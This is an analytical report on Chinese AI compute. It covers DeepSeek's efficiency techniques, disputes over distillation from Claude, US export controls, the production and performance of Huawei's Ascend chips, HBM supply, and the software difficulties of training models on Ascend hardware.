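V4 no longer has the four-server limit. Its software divides the experts into small groups and starts calculating with one group while data for the next are still arriving. In tests on Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with software that doesn't overlap calculation and data transfer. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that anything faster adds little. At the pace V3's chips achieved in training, that would be 56 gigabytes a second, close to the 50 that each chip had between servers. Good software can therefore make up for much of the link speed Nvidia removed from the H800.

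### Distillation

A lab can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on answers from someone else's stronger model. To teach a model hard tasks, a lab usually has it make many attempts, checks the results and adjusts the parameters. One attempt can be thousands of tokens long and yield only a pass or a fail. In distillation, the stronger model's complete answer shows the model what to do at every step.

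Labs often distill their own models. DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from its R1 series into V3 in the final stage of training. For V3.2, it trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model on their answers. That model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and further training closed the gap. But it had started from the same base model as the specialists, so a lab that distills a foreign model will probably get a weaker result.

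American companies object when competitors take their models' answers without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

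Anthropic's September count was far higher, at nearly 200 million exchanges across five campaigns, and the company attributed 151 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). It linked another campaign to Moonshot, which has denied the accusations.

Anthropic can see its own traffic, but it competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government's help against them. Its counts also don't show how many of the answers a lab used for training or how much better the resulting model became.

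If each of the 200 million answers was 2,000 tokens long, they would total 400 billion tokens, about 1% as much text as V4-Pro was trained on. A model of V4-Pro's size could generate that text with about 4 × 10²² operations, or 0.4% of the number used to train it. Chinese labs have more than enough computing power to produce that much text, but they lack a model good enough to write it. By distilling such a model, they benefit from training runs and experiments done on chips that the controls keep from them. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that, as of June, export controls did not cover this kind of copying.

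Distillation replaces only part of the work, though. The lab still has to train a capable base model on tens of trillions of tokens, and copying a teacher model's answers will not by itself make the new model much better than the teacher.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new methods had cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. That would leave 2 million to 20 million of the 200 million exchanges, and the higher figure is still more than the February total. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can't count accounts it hasn't detected. Distillers can also turn to other companies' models. K3 and V4.1-Flash both came out before the announcement, so any effect should appear first in later models.

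### Did the embargo make Chinese labs efficient?

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that when R1 appeared in January 2025, technical commentators credited its low cost partly to ingenuity under export controls. The paper by Zhao and colleagues partly supports this view, describing several of V3's features as responses to the H800's limitations, especially the slow links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers also designed a network that could connect 16,384 chips, but they installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

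Even so, most of the methods would have been useful without export controls. The four-server limit exists because links between servers are slower than links inside them. Links inside a server are four times as fast on the H800 and would be nine times as fast on an H100 with the same network, so the limit would make sense there too. Training with 8-bit numbers takes advantage of the H800's arithmetic speed, which Nvidia had not reduced, and a smaller cache saves money on any chip.

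Many of the ideas are also American or older than the controls. Google researchers published important work on mixtures of experts in 2017 and 2021. DeepSeek credits its prediction of extra tokens to a 2024 paper by Meta researchers. Nvidia's software already supported 8-bit training. American labs have the same reason to save computing power, since a lab that needs half as much per answer can serve twice as many users.

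Liang's account of how DeepSeek developed latent attention has little to do with the embargo. In the 2024 interview, he said that a young researcher had looked at how attention mechanisms were evolving and decided to design an alternative. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months getting it to work. Liang also said that DeepSeek was studying new designs to build stronger models with "limited resources", but that could mean chips or money. Halving a training run's chip-hours helps a lab that is short of either, so efficient models don't show which one a lab lacks.

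Scarcity was also not enough to make a lab inventive. Every Chinese developer faced the same controls, but Liang's interviewer observed that most had copied the design of Meta's Llama.

Liang didn't think Chinese labs were especially efficient, either. He estimated that the best of them needed twice as much compute as the best foreign labs because of weaker model designs and training methods. They also needed twice as much data, and therefore compute, because they learned less from each piece of text:

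2 × 2 = 4 times the compute for the same result

By this estimate, a Chinese lab with 20,000 chips could do only as much as a leading American lab with 5,000. Liang gave no measurements to support the figure, and it may soon have become outdated for DeepSeek, which released V3 five months after the interview. But he gave it 21 months after the first controls, so if scarcity forces labs to become efficient, it had not yet made Chinese labs more efficient than American ones.

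DeepSeek has since found that some weaknesses call for more compute. The V3.2 paper attributes the shortcomings of open models partly to too little computing in the final stage of training. DeepSeek raised its spending on that stage to more than 10% of the cost of the main stage, from 0.2% for V3.

### Efficiency and chips multiply

In January 2025, John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that DeepSeek showed the limits of export controls. In his view, the controls had given Chinese engineers a strong reason to use computing power more efficiently, and they built a competitive model that needed relatively little of it.

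The usual reply is that efficiency multiplies whatever chips a lab has:

effective compute = chips × output per chip

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so OpenAI can use them. If a new method doubled the output per chip, DeepSeek's 20,000 chips would do the work of 40,000, and OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would do the work of 3.4 million. OpenAI would gain 85 times as much extra capacity for users and experiments. The lag between the two labs' best models wouldn't change, though, because it depends on the ratio of their compute, which would stay the same.

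A more efficient method narrows the gap only when the richer lab can't use it or doesn't need it. This is partly true of DeepSeek's workarounds for slow links between chips, since a lab with full-speed links has less waiting time to remove. The workarounds recover some of the performance lost to the export controls.

Labs also tend to use the computing power they save to build bigger models, so better methods have not reduced Moonshot's need for chips. Moonshot's K3 has nearly three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* contrasts with R1's discount pricing.

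Villasenor's argument is stronger for a fixed level of ability. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a model that needs ten times the compute a lab has today will be within its reach in about two years, with no extra chips. Chip controls can delay this but probably can't prevent it. By then, though, labs with more chips will have used the same methods to build something better.

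## Chinese-made chips: performance and production

To get more chips without US permission, Chinese labs need domestic manufacturers. The largest by far is Huawei, which makes the Ascend series. Each Ascend chip is less powerful than one of Nvidia's current chips, and in 2026 Huawei can't make enough to meet demand.

### From wafer to server

Huawei designs the Ascend chip and SMIC manufactures it. SMIC prints the circuits on round silicon wafers 30 centimetres across and cuts each wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant then mounts two working dies next to the memory on a thin slab of wiring, and the finished chip goes into a server.

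Each stage of production loses some output. One defect can ruin a die, and one bad layer can ruin a stack of memory. A packaging failure wastes the most, because it ruins two good dies and all the memory beside them. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the packages fail.

Production is also slow. JP Morgan's analysts, cited in 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*, estimate that turning a blank wafer into a complete chip takes six months, and packaging and assembly take two more. Installing the chips in a data centre takes about four more months. Production time therefore accounts for part of the waits of more than a year that Benjamin Ho of Maybank described to Kok and colleagues. Even a buyer at the front of the queue would wait eight months if SMIC had not yet started the wafers for that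 order.

### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

The table gives peak speed as a multiple of the H100's. Link speeds are for one direction, whereas Nvidia usually advertises the total for both directions.

| Chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Link speed, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.3 | 64 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
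| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | 0.9 |

(The 910C is essentially two 910Bs in one package, so the 910B's bandwidth and link speed here are simply half the 910C's. Published speeds for the 910B vary by about 40%.)

Huawei's 910B has a total processing performance of 5,120, more than twice the H20's, according to a Bernstein report that Epoch AI cites in its notes on chip sales. Nvidia needs a licence to sell chips to China at 4,800 or above. Chinese buyers could therefore get more processing power from Huawei than from the H20, the best chip Nvidia could offer them. But the H20's memory was 2.5 times as fast as the 910B's, which made it better for generating text.

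Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is slower than its predecessor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted this in 2025, when Huawei published its plans, and interpreted it as a hint of problems in Chinese chip manufacturing. The 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR is designed for reading a user's input, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and probably uses cheaper, slower memory than HBM. The 950DT has fast memory for writing the answer and was due in the last quarter of 2026.

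Nvidia's B300 is five times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 8 bits and nearly seven times as fast at 4 bits. The Council and Epoch AI expect Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with each of the next two generations, and its Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 appeared. These are all peak speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

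### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for some of this by joining more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of the 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in one rack. Huawei's system uses copper cables inside each rack and optical fibres between racks. Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes* counts 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

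Every chip in a CloudMatrix can exchange 0.4 terabytes a second with any of the other 383. An Nvidia B300 exchanges 0.9 terabytes a second with the 71 others in its rack, but only 0.1 with chips outside that rack. Huawei's system is therefore slower for a job that fits on 72 chips but faster for one that needs 200. Its larger network suits mixture-of-experts models, which labs can spread over hundreds of chips with a few experts on each.

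The cost is electricity. A CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Its arithmetic advantage is much smaller:

CloudMatrix: 384 × 0.8 ≈ 307 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's rack of 72 B200s: 72 × 2.5 = 180 H100-equivalents

So it needs more than twice as much power per operation. But it also has about 3.5 times as much memory, so the two systems use similar amounts of power per gigabyte. China has plenty of electricity and data-centre space, so the extra power use is much less of a problem there than it would be in the United States.

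The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, links 8,192 of the 950 chips. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* gives its size as 128 racks on 1,000 square metres of floor. Its theoretical computing power equals that of about 4,100 H100s, roughly twice that of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3.

At this size Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system, and traffic between distant chips has to share the links in between. The 1.0 terabyte a second in the table measures how fast each chip can send data into the network, not how fast the data reach the other end. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the whole system works.

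### What SMIC can make

The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength short enough to draw the finest lines in a single exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it ship one to China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

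SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense until 2030, since SMIC's next process increases density by only around 20% and TSMC is improving too.

Huawei can use more silicon to compensate, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies shrinks exponentially with area:

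share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an Epoch AI example, 70% of the dies for a small, 137-square-millimetre phone processor are usable, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The next table applies the same rate to the two Ascend chips and ignores waste at the wafer's edge.

| | 910C | 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of one die, mm² | 665 | 400 |
| Share of good dies | 18% | 35% |
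| Good dies per wafer | 19 | 62 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 9 | 31 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 7.5 | 16 |

The 950 is the slower chip, but SMIC would get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making it. The exact gain depends on the defect rate, which is secret. Mizuho's analyst put the 910C's yield at around 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025), and at that rate SMIC would get about 1.7 times as much. The 950 also uses a newer SMIC process, which may have more defects at first. Still, a smaller die looks like a sensible choice for a company that has to rely on SMIC, so the drop in speed is weaker evidence of a crisis than the Council suggests.

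SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. At the yields in the table, and if a fifth of the packages fail, Huawei would need about 3,600 wafers a month to make all the 950s that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. Huawei's phones and other companies' AI chips also need advanced wafers, and JP Morgan is more cautious about SMIC's output. But yields would have to be several times worse before SMIC became the main limit.

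SMIC's factories are full, but that doesn't show that it lacks room for more Ascends. SMIC reported utilisation of 97.3% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second and close to Ho's 98%, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). The figure is the whole company's wafer output divided by its estimated capacity, and advanced lines make up only about an eighth of the total. Consumer electronics brought in 41% of wafer revenue. SMIC's co-chief executive mentioned strong AI-related demand, but the examples in Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, are power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers.

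### Foreign parts and the memory shortage

Many of Huawei's Ascend chips are only partly Chinese. A teardown of a 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei was not allowed to buy from TSMC, but in 2024 it obtained about $500 million worth of wafers through another company, Sophgo. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that this gave Huawei more than 2.9 million dies, which would be enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

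Chinese companies also hoarded HBM. They collected about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each before the American ban took effect at the turn of 2025. A 910C needs eight:

13 million ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Epoch AI thinks Huawei got about 80% of the stacks. At the start of 2026, Huawei had enough for around 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects it to run out during the year.

After that Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, which is just starting to make HBM in quantity. HBM is harder to produce than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to grind each layer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, cut thousands of vertical holes through it and fill them with copper. American rules cover machines that fill these holes and some that cut them, but not Tokyo Electron's cutting machines. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply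 enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs in 2026.

Smugglers supply some more HBM, bringing it in with decoy processors and through Hong Kong, according to a report by The Information summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). The decoys may exploit a gap in the American rule, which doesn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM. Epoch AI guesses that smuggled memory could go into about 80,000 of the 950DTs, based on unusual jumps in the sales of two Samsung distributors, but calls this estimate speculative.

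Prices reflect the same shortage. Within two months, Huawei raised the indicative price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50%, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters. A B300 costs about $40,000 and does five times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, counting those with smuggled memory.

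### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei doesn't publish its chip output, and no good figure exists for 2023. Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2024 because analysts paid little attention to earlier years and production was probably small.

| Year | Ascend chips, Epoch AI's estimate | Other estimates | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | None | None with a usable range | None |
| 2024 | 450,000 | 200,000 (Financial Times, 910B only) to 507,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 180,000 (90% range 130,000 to 240,000) |
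| 2025 | 800,000 | 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis) | 530,000 (90% range 450,000 to 620,000) |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million (Huawei's expectation, in the Wall Street Journal) | 880,000 |

Analysts' estimates for 2025 vary more than the range suggests. Epoch AI relied mostly on SemiAnalysis's work for that year because it was the most detailed, but Bernstein expected 700,000 chips, with far fewer 910Cs. The 2026 figure is a forecast, and half of it comes from Huawei's own target of 750,000 units of the 950PR.

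Some of the figures for 2026 also count dies rather than chips. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. The newer chips have two dies each, so the plan amounted to roughly 800,000 chips, compared with the 1.5 million in the table.

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by the same measure, or about 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Chinese buyers have still been buying whatever Huawei can make. According to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026), the 910C had sold out by August, and domestic chips still couldn't fully replace Nvidia's H200.

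Nvidia had an estimated 55% of the Chinese market in 2025. If it sold nothing there and demand stayed the same, the other suppliers would have to sell 2.2 times as much (1 ÷ 0.45) to replace it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output grows 1.9-fold in 2026 when measured in chips and 1.7-fold in computing power. Chinese companies want many more chips than the year before, but this growth would leave a gap even if their demand stayed flat.

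### The data centre at Horinger

Satellite images allow a rough check on where the chips go. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, examines Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Epoch AI counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat they could remove, and so how much power the servers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running.

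Three of the four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips appeared to be in use. Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B, which together equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect the fourth building to start up by the end of December. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when the next building should open with 950DTs.

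The images show buildings and fans but no chips, so Cottier and Bye chose the mix of chips using Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales. Horinger therefore isn't independent evidence for those estimates. It does show that they are plausible, since the site would hold about 11% of the 910Cs sold by March 2026. China's biggest sites are also far behind the American frontier. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

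### Other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, a Beijing company spun off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is Huawei's best-documented rival. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's accounts that it sold about 25,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. Each has roughly a quarter of an H100's speed, so the 2025 sales equal about 29,000 H100s, or 5% of Huawei's total. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including its faster 690.

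Baidu designs the Kunlun chips, and Alibaba's chip unit, Pingtouge (also called T-Head), designs processors for the group's data centres. Both companies can use their own chips in their clouds without first winning outside customers. Hygon makes server processors based on technology it licensed from AMD and also sells AI accelerators. By January 2026, at least nine Chinese companies had each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, according to GMT8 Press' *At least nine Chinese AI chip companies have shipped over 10,000 units* (2026).

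This competition gives buyers more choice but doesn't necessarily give China more computing power, because most of these companies want the same scarce HBM, and SMIC makes chips for both Cambricon and Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as the other companies grow.

### Have the controls made China more self-reliant?

Critics have long argued that US export controls would create the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. Chinese firms that could no longer buy Nvidia's chips would buy from Huawei and Cambricon, which would use the money and customer feedback to improve their chips.

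Cambricon's accounts are consistent with this. In 2024 a single customer, widely assumed to be ByteDance, provided 79% of its revenue. In 2025, when Washington halted H20 sales, revenue grew more than fivefold, four new large buyers appeared and the average price of a Siyuan 590 rose by 26%. Beijing has also helped domestic chipmakers. Its hold on the H200 keeps customers for their chips, and in 2024 it set up its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan. But the first two funds date from 2014 and 2019, so Beijing was funding self-reliance well before the 2022 controls and would surely have continued without them.

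Higher demand can't quickly increase the supply of HBM. Limits on Nvidia's sales send customers to Huawei, but limits on equipment and memory keep Huawei from supplying them all. In late 2024, when Chinese companies could still legally buy foreign HBM, they stockpiled enough within months for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Two years later, Chinese factories can supply enough for 240,000 Huawei chips a year. SMIC can apparently make many more dies than that, so Huawei could probably have built far more chips in 2026 if it had still been allowed to buy HBM from Samsung. Instead, new demand has largely raised prices.

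Those prices also give Chinese memory makers a good reason to expand, and CXMT should be able to process more than three times as many HBM wafers at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2026. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone. That would be 1% of Nvidia's output. The chips themselves would also have begun to replace memory as the limit, because Nvidia would get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory.

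Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030. That is at least 13 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028. Huawei also plans to start stacking processor dies in its AI chips in 2030, which raises density without better lithography. The United States doesn't restrict most of the bonding machines this requires. Huawei is practising on phone chips, where small dies and low heat make stacking much easier.

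Predictions from both sides can now be checked. The US Commerce Department predicted in 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but Epoch AI estimates that it made four times that many. The department may have meant only chips without foreign parts, in which case it could have been right. The Council on Foreign Relations correctly expected Huawei's 2026 chip to be weaker than the previous one, but total output kept growing. Huawei avoided part of the memory shortage by designing the 950PR to work without HBM.

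A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Fifteen months later, Huawei was asking customers to supply their own memory. In the state-run Global Times, Ma makes the more cautious claim that the shift to domestic chips is irreversible whatever Washington does. That may well be true of what Chinese companies buy, but it doesn't mean they can get enough chips.

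Production has grown faster than optimists in Washington expected, partly because Huawei has used foreign parts that it can't easily replace. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2026, more than 40% of the computing power comes from chips with stockpiled or smuggled memory. The 2027 figures should show how much Huawei can make without the stockpile.

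## Software for Chinese-made chips and attempts to train on them

A chip's specifications give the speed it could reach if software kept it busy all the time. AMD's MI355X has about the same peak speed as Nvidia's B200, but on the day DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, the MI355X could run the model at only one or two tokens a second per user. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that AMD's engineers then raised the chip's output more than a hundredfold in 26 days on the same hardware, almost entirely by replacing general-purpose PyTorch code with routines written for the chip. Huawei's chips need the same kind of work.

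### From a line of code to the chip

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free software library. One line of PyTorch code can multiply a table of numbers representing a batch of tokens by a table of parameters. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch checks the tables' sizes and number formats and passes the job to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. cuBLAS has many versions of this multiplication, each tuned for certain sizes, formats and chip generations, and selects a suitable one.

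A kernel is a routine that runs on an AI chip. After a compiler translates the kernel into the chip's instructions, CUDA, the software layer between programs and Nvidia's chips, puts it in a queue, and the chip divides the work among thousands of threads. While some threads wait for data, the chip runs others, so the programmer doesn't have to plan every transfer. If no library has the right kernel, a researcher can write one in CUDA's version of C++ or in Triton, a simpler language whose compiler works out many of the details.

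The same line of PyTorch can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. An add-on called torch_npu matches each PyTorch operation with a kernel from CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA (*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, 2026). The kernel uses a matrix unit for large multiplications, a vector unit for simpler calculations on long rows of numbers, and an engine that moves data between the chip's memories.

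| Task | Nvidia | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting PyTorch to the chip | Built into PyTorch | torch_npu |
| Tuned kernels | cuBLAS and other libraries | CANN's operator library |
| Writing new kernels | CUDA C++, Triton, TileLang | AscendC, Triton-Ascend, TileLang |
| Moving data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Serving models to users | vLLM and others | vLLM-Ascend and others |

A researcher may hardly notice the change of chip if CANN has a good kernel for every operation. If a kernel is missing, somebody has to write it, usually in AscendC, Huawei's extension of C++. As *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) describes, the programmer cuts the tables into tiles that fit a small buffer on the chip, then copies each tile in, does the calculation and copies the result out, using queues to coordinate the three stages. A small mistake in rounding or memory alignment can produce a kernel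 that runs but gives wrong numbers. AI models almost never wrote a correct AscendC kernel at the first attempt, partly because their training data contained so little AscendC code.

Triton also works on Ascend chips, but slowly. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) left Triton out of its speed tests on the 910B because Triton's kernels took far longer than Huawei's own.

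### Where the time goes

The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a research centre, ran into most of these problems when it trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro further on Huawei's 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that with the publicly available settings, only 11.67% of the chips' peak speed went into the model's own arithmetic.

In one training step, the chips ran 206,503 kernels. Several parts of V4 had no Ascend kernel, so PyTorch broke them down into long chains of basic operations, each of which read its data from memory and wrote the result back. The chips converted numbers between formats 40,063 times, which took 6% of the computing time. A single kernel for training V4's sparse attention took another 17%, but the chips' arithmetic units were active for less than a tenth of that time because they were mostly waiting for scattered pieces of data.

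The chips also spent 52% of their working time exchanging data. Each processor had only 64 gigabytes of memory, so the original settings split single multiplications among four processors, which then had to combine their results in every layer. The institute reduced the number of processors sharing a multiplication to two for the attention layers. It also merged many small kernels into larger ones and used an AI agent to tune the slowest kernels. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, so the same chips did almost three times as much work.

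Numerical differences are harder to find because they don't cause a crash. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts at a task and another adjusts the parameters, and both should calculate the same probability for each token. When the institute tried reinforcement learning with the smaller V4-Flash on 64 of the 910C chips, training collapsed at around step 130. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) traces the collapse to two small mismatches. The programs applied a cap on very large values inconsistently, and they loaded the corrections for the model's router at different precision. V4-Flash picks six experts per token in each of its 43 layers. A tiny difference can change which expert ranks sixth, and the effect grows from layer to layer. After the institute fixed both mismatches, training stayed stable for all 150 steps of the test, only about 20 steps past the earlier collapse.

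China Telecom had a similar problem before a training run on thousands of chips, when the model's prediction error changed differently on two kinds of hardware. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team looks for such faults. They start with a tiny model on one chip, add chips and layers until the difference appears, then save the intermediate results on both platforms and compare them. In this case the first predictions matched but the parameter updates didn't, because the software handled weight decay, a small pull on the parameters towards zero, differently on the two platforms.

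Large training runs also break down often, even on Nvidia's chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. The whole cluster sits idle while engineers find the cause, so poor diagnostic tools make each interruption longer.

Nvidia's software has hidden errors too. For more than a week after V4-Pro came out, one of Nvidia's own inference programs silently corrupted the model's calculations, until Shan and colleagues found the cause and wrote a fix. But users of Nvidia chips could switch to either of two other programs that had worked from the first day. On Ascend chips, the popular program vLLM needs a separate version that replaces large parts of the original and has only some of its features.

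### Why inference is easier to move

Training includes a backward pass through the model, which needs its own kernels. The attention kernel that took 17% of the institute's computing time was one of these, and a lab that only serves the model does not need it.

Inference also needs fewer chips to work together. Huawei's published test of V4-Flash used groups of 16. If one group fails, the others can keep answering users, whereas one failed chip in a training run can stop thousands of others. A rounding error during inference affects one answer, but in training it changes the parameters and influences every later step. Engineers can also spend weeks tuning the software for one finished model, while researchers developing the next one keep changing its design.

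*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from Huawei, finds that arithmetic speed usually limits training, memory bandwidth usually limits inference, and Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic speed for their memory bandwidth. By that measure, the Ascend 910B is better suited to training than to inference. But labs have mostly used Ascends for inference, which suggests that the obstacles to training are software, reliability and the links between chips.

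### Training runs from 2023 to 2025

The voice-recognition company iFlytek was one of the first to commit to Ascend chips for training. It has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so it had little choice. In October 2023 iFlytek and Huawei opened a joint computing cluster, and in January 2024 iFlytek said it had trained its Spark 3.5 model there.

Huawei has published much more detail about its own models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters that learned from 13.2 trillion tokens on 8,192 Ascends:

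6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

This is about three times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek used for V3. Huawei raised utilisation from an initial 43% to 52% by merging kernels and overlapping calculation with communication. It also changed the model's design to prevent sudden jumps in error, which can ruin a training run, and reports that none occurred. If the chips were 910Bs, as their 64 gigabytes of memory suggest, the arithmetic would have taken roughly 80 to 100 days without interruptions.

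A mixture-of-experts model such as Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, is harder to train than a dense model because its tokens don't all go through the same calculations. Huawei simulated about 10,000 possible designs to find one that suited its chips, then trained the model on about 6,000 of those chips. Utilisation was 30%, up from 18.9% in an earlier version of the system.

The chosen design is very similar to V3's, with the same number of layers and experts, so the two runs allow a rough comparison of the chips in practice:

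V3: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 2.664 million chip-hours ≈ 5.6 million tokens per H800 per hour

Pangu Ultra MoE: 1.46 million tokens a second × 3,600 ÷ 6,000 chips ≈ 0.9 million tokens per Ascend per hour

One H800 therefore did the work of about six Ascends. The H800's peak speed is a little over three times the 910B's, which leaves a factor of nearly two unexplained. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers and Pangu's slightly larger size account for some of that, and less efficient software for the Ascends probably accounts for much of the rest.

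Huawei also worked on inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to spread the experts of DeepSeek's models across many chips in the company's 384-chip system, using kernels that combine computation with communication.

DeepSeek, an outside lab, had a much worse experience. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged it to use Ascends after R1's success, and that it had tried to train R1's successor, R2, on them. DeepSeek could not complete a single successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Tom's Hardware lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN.

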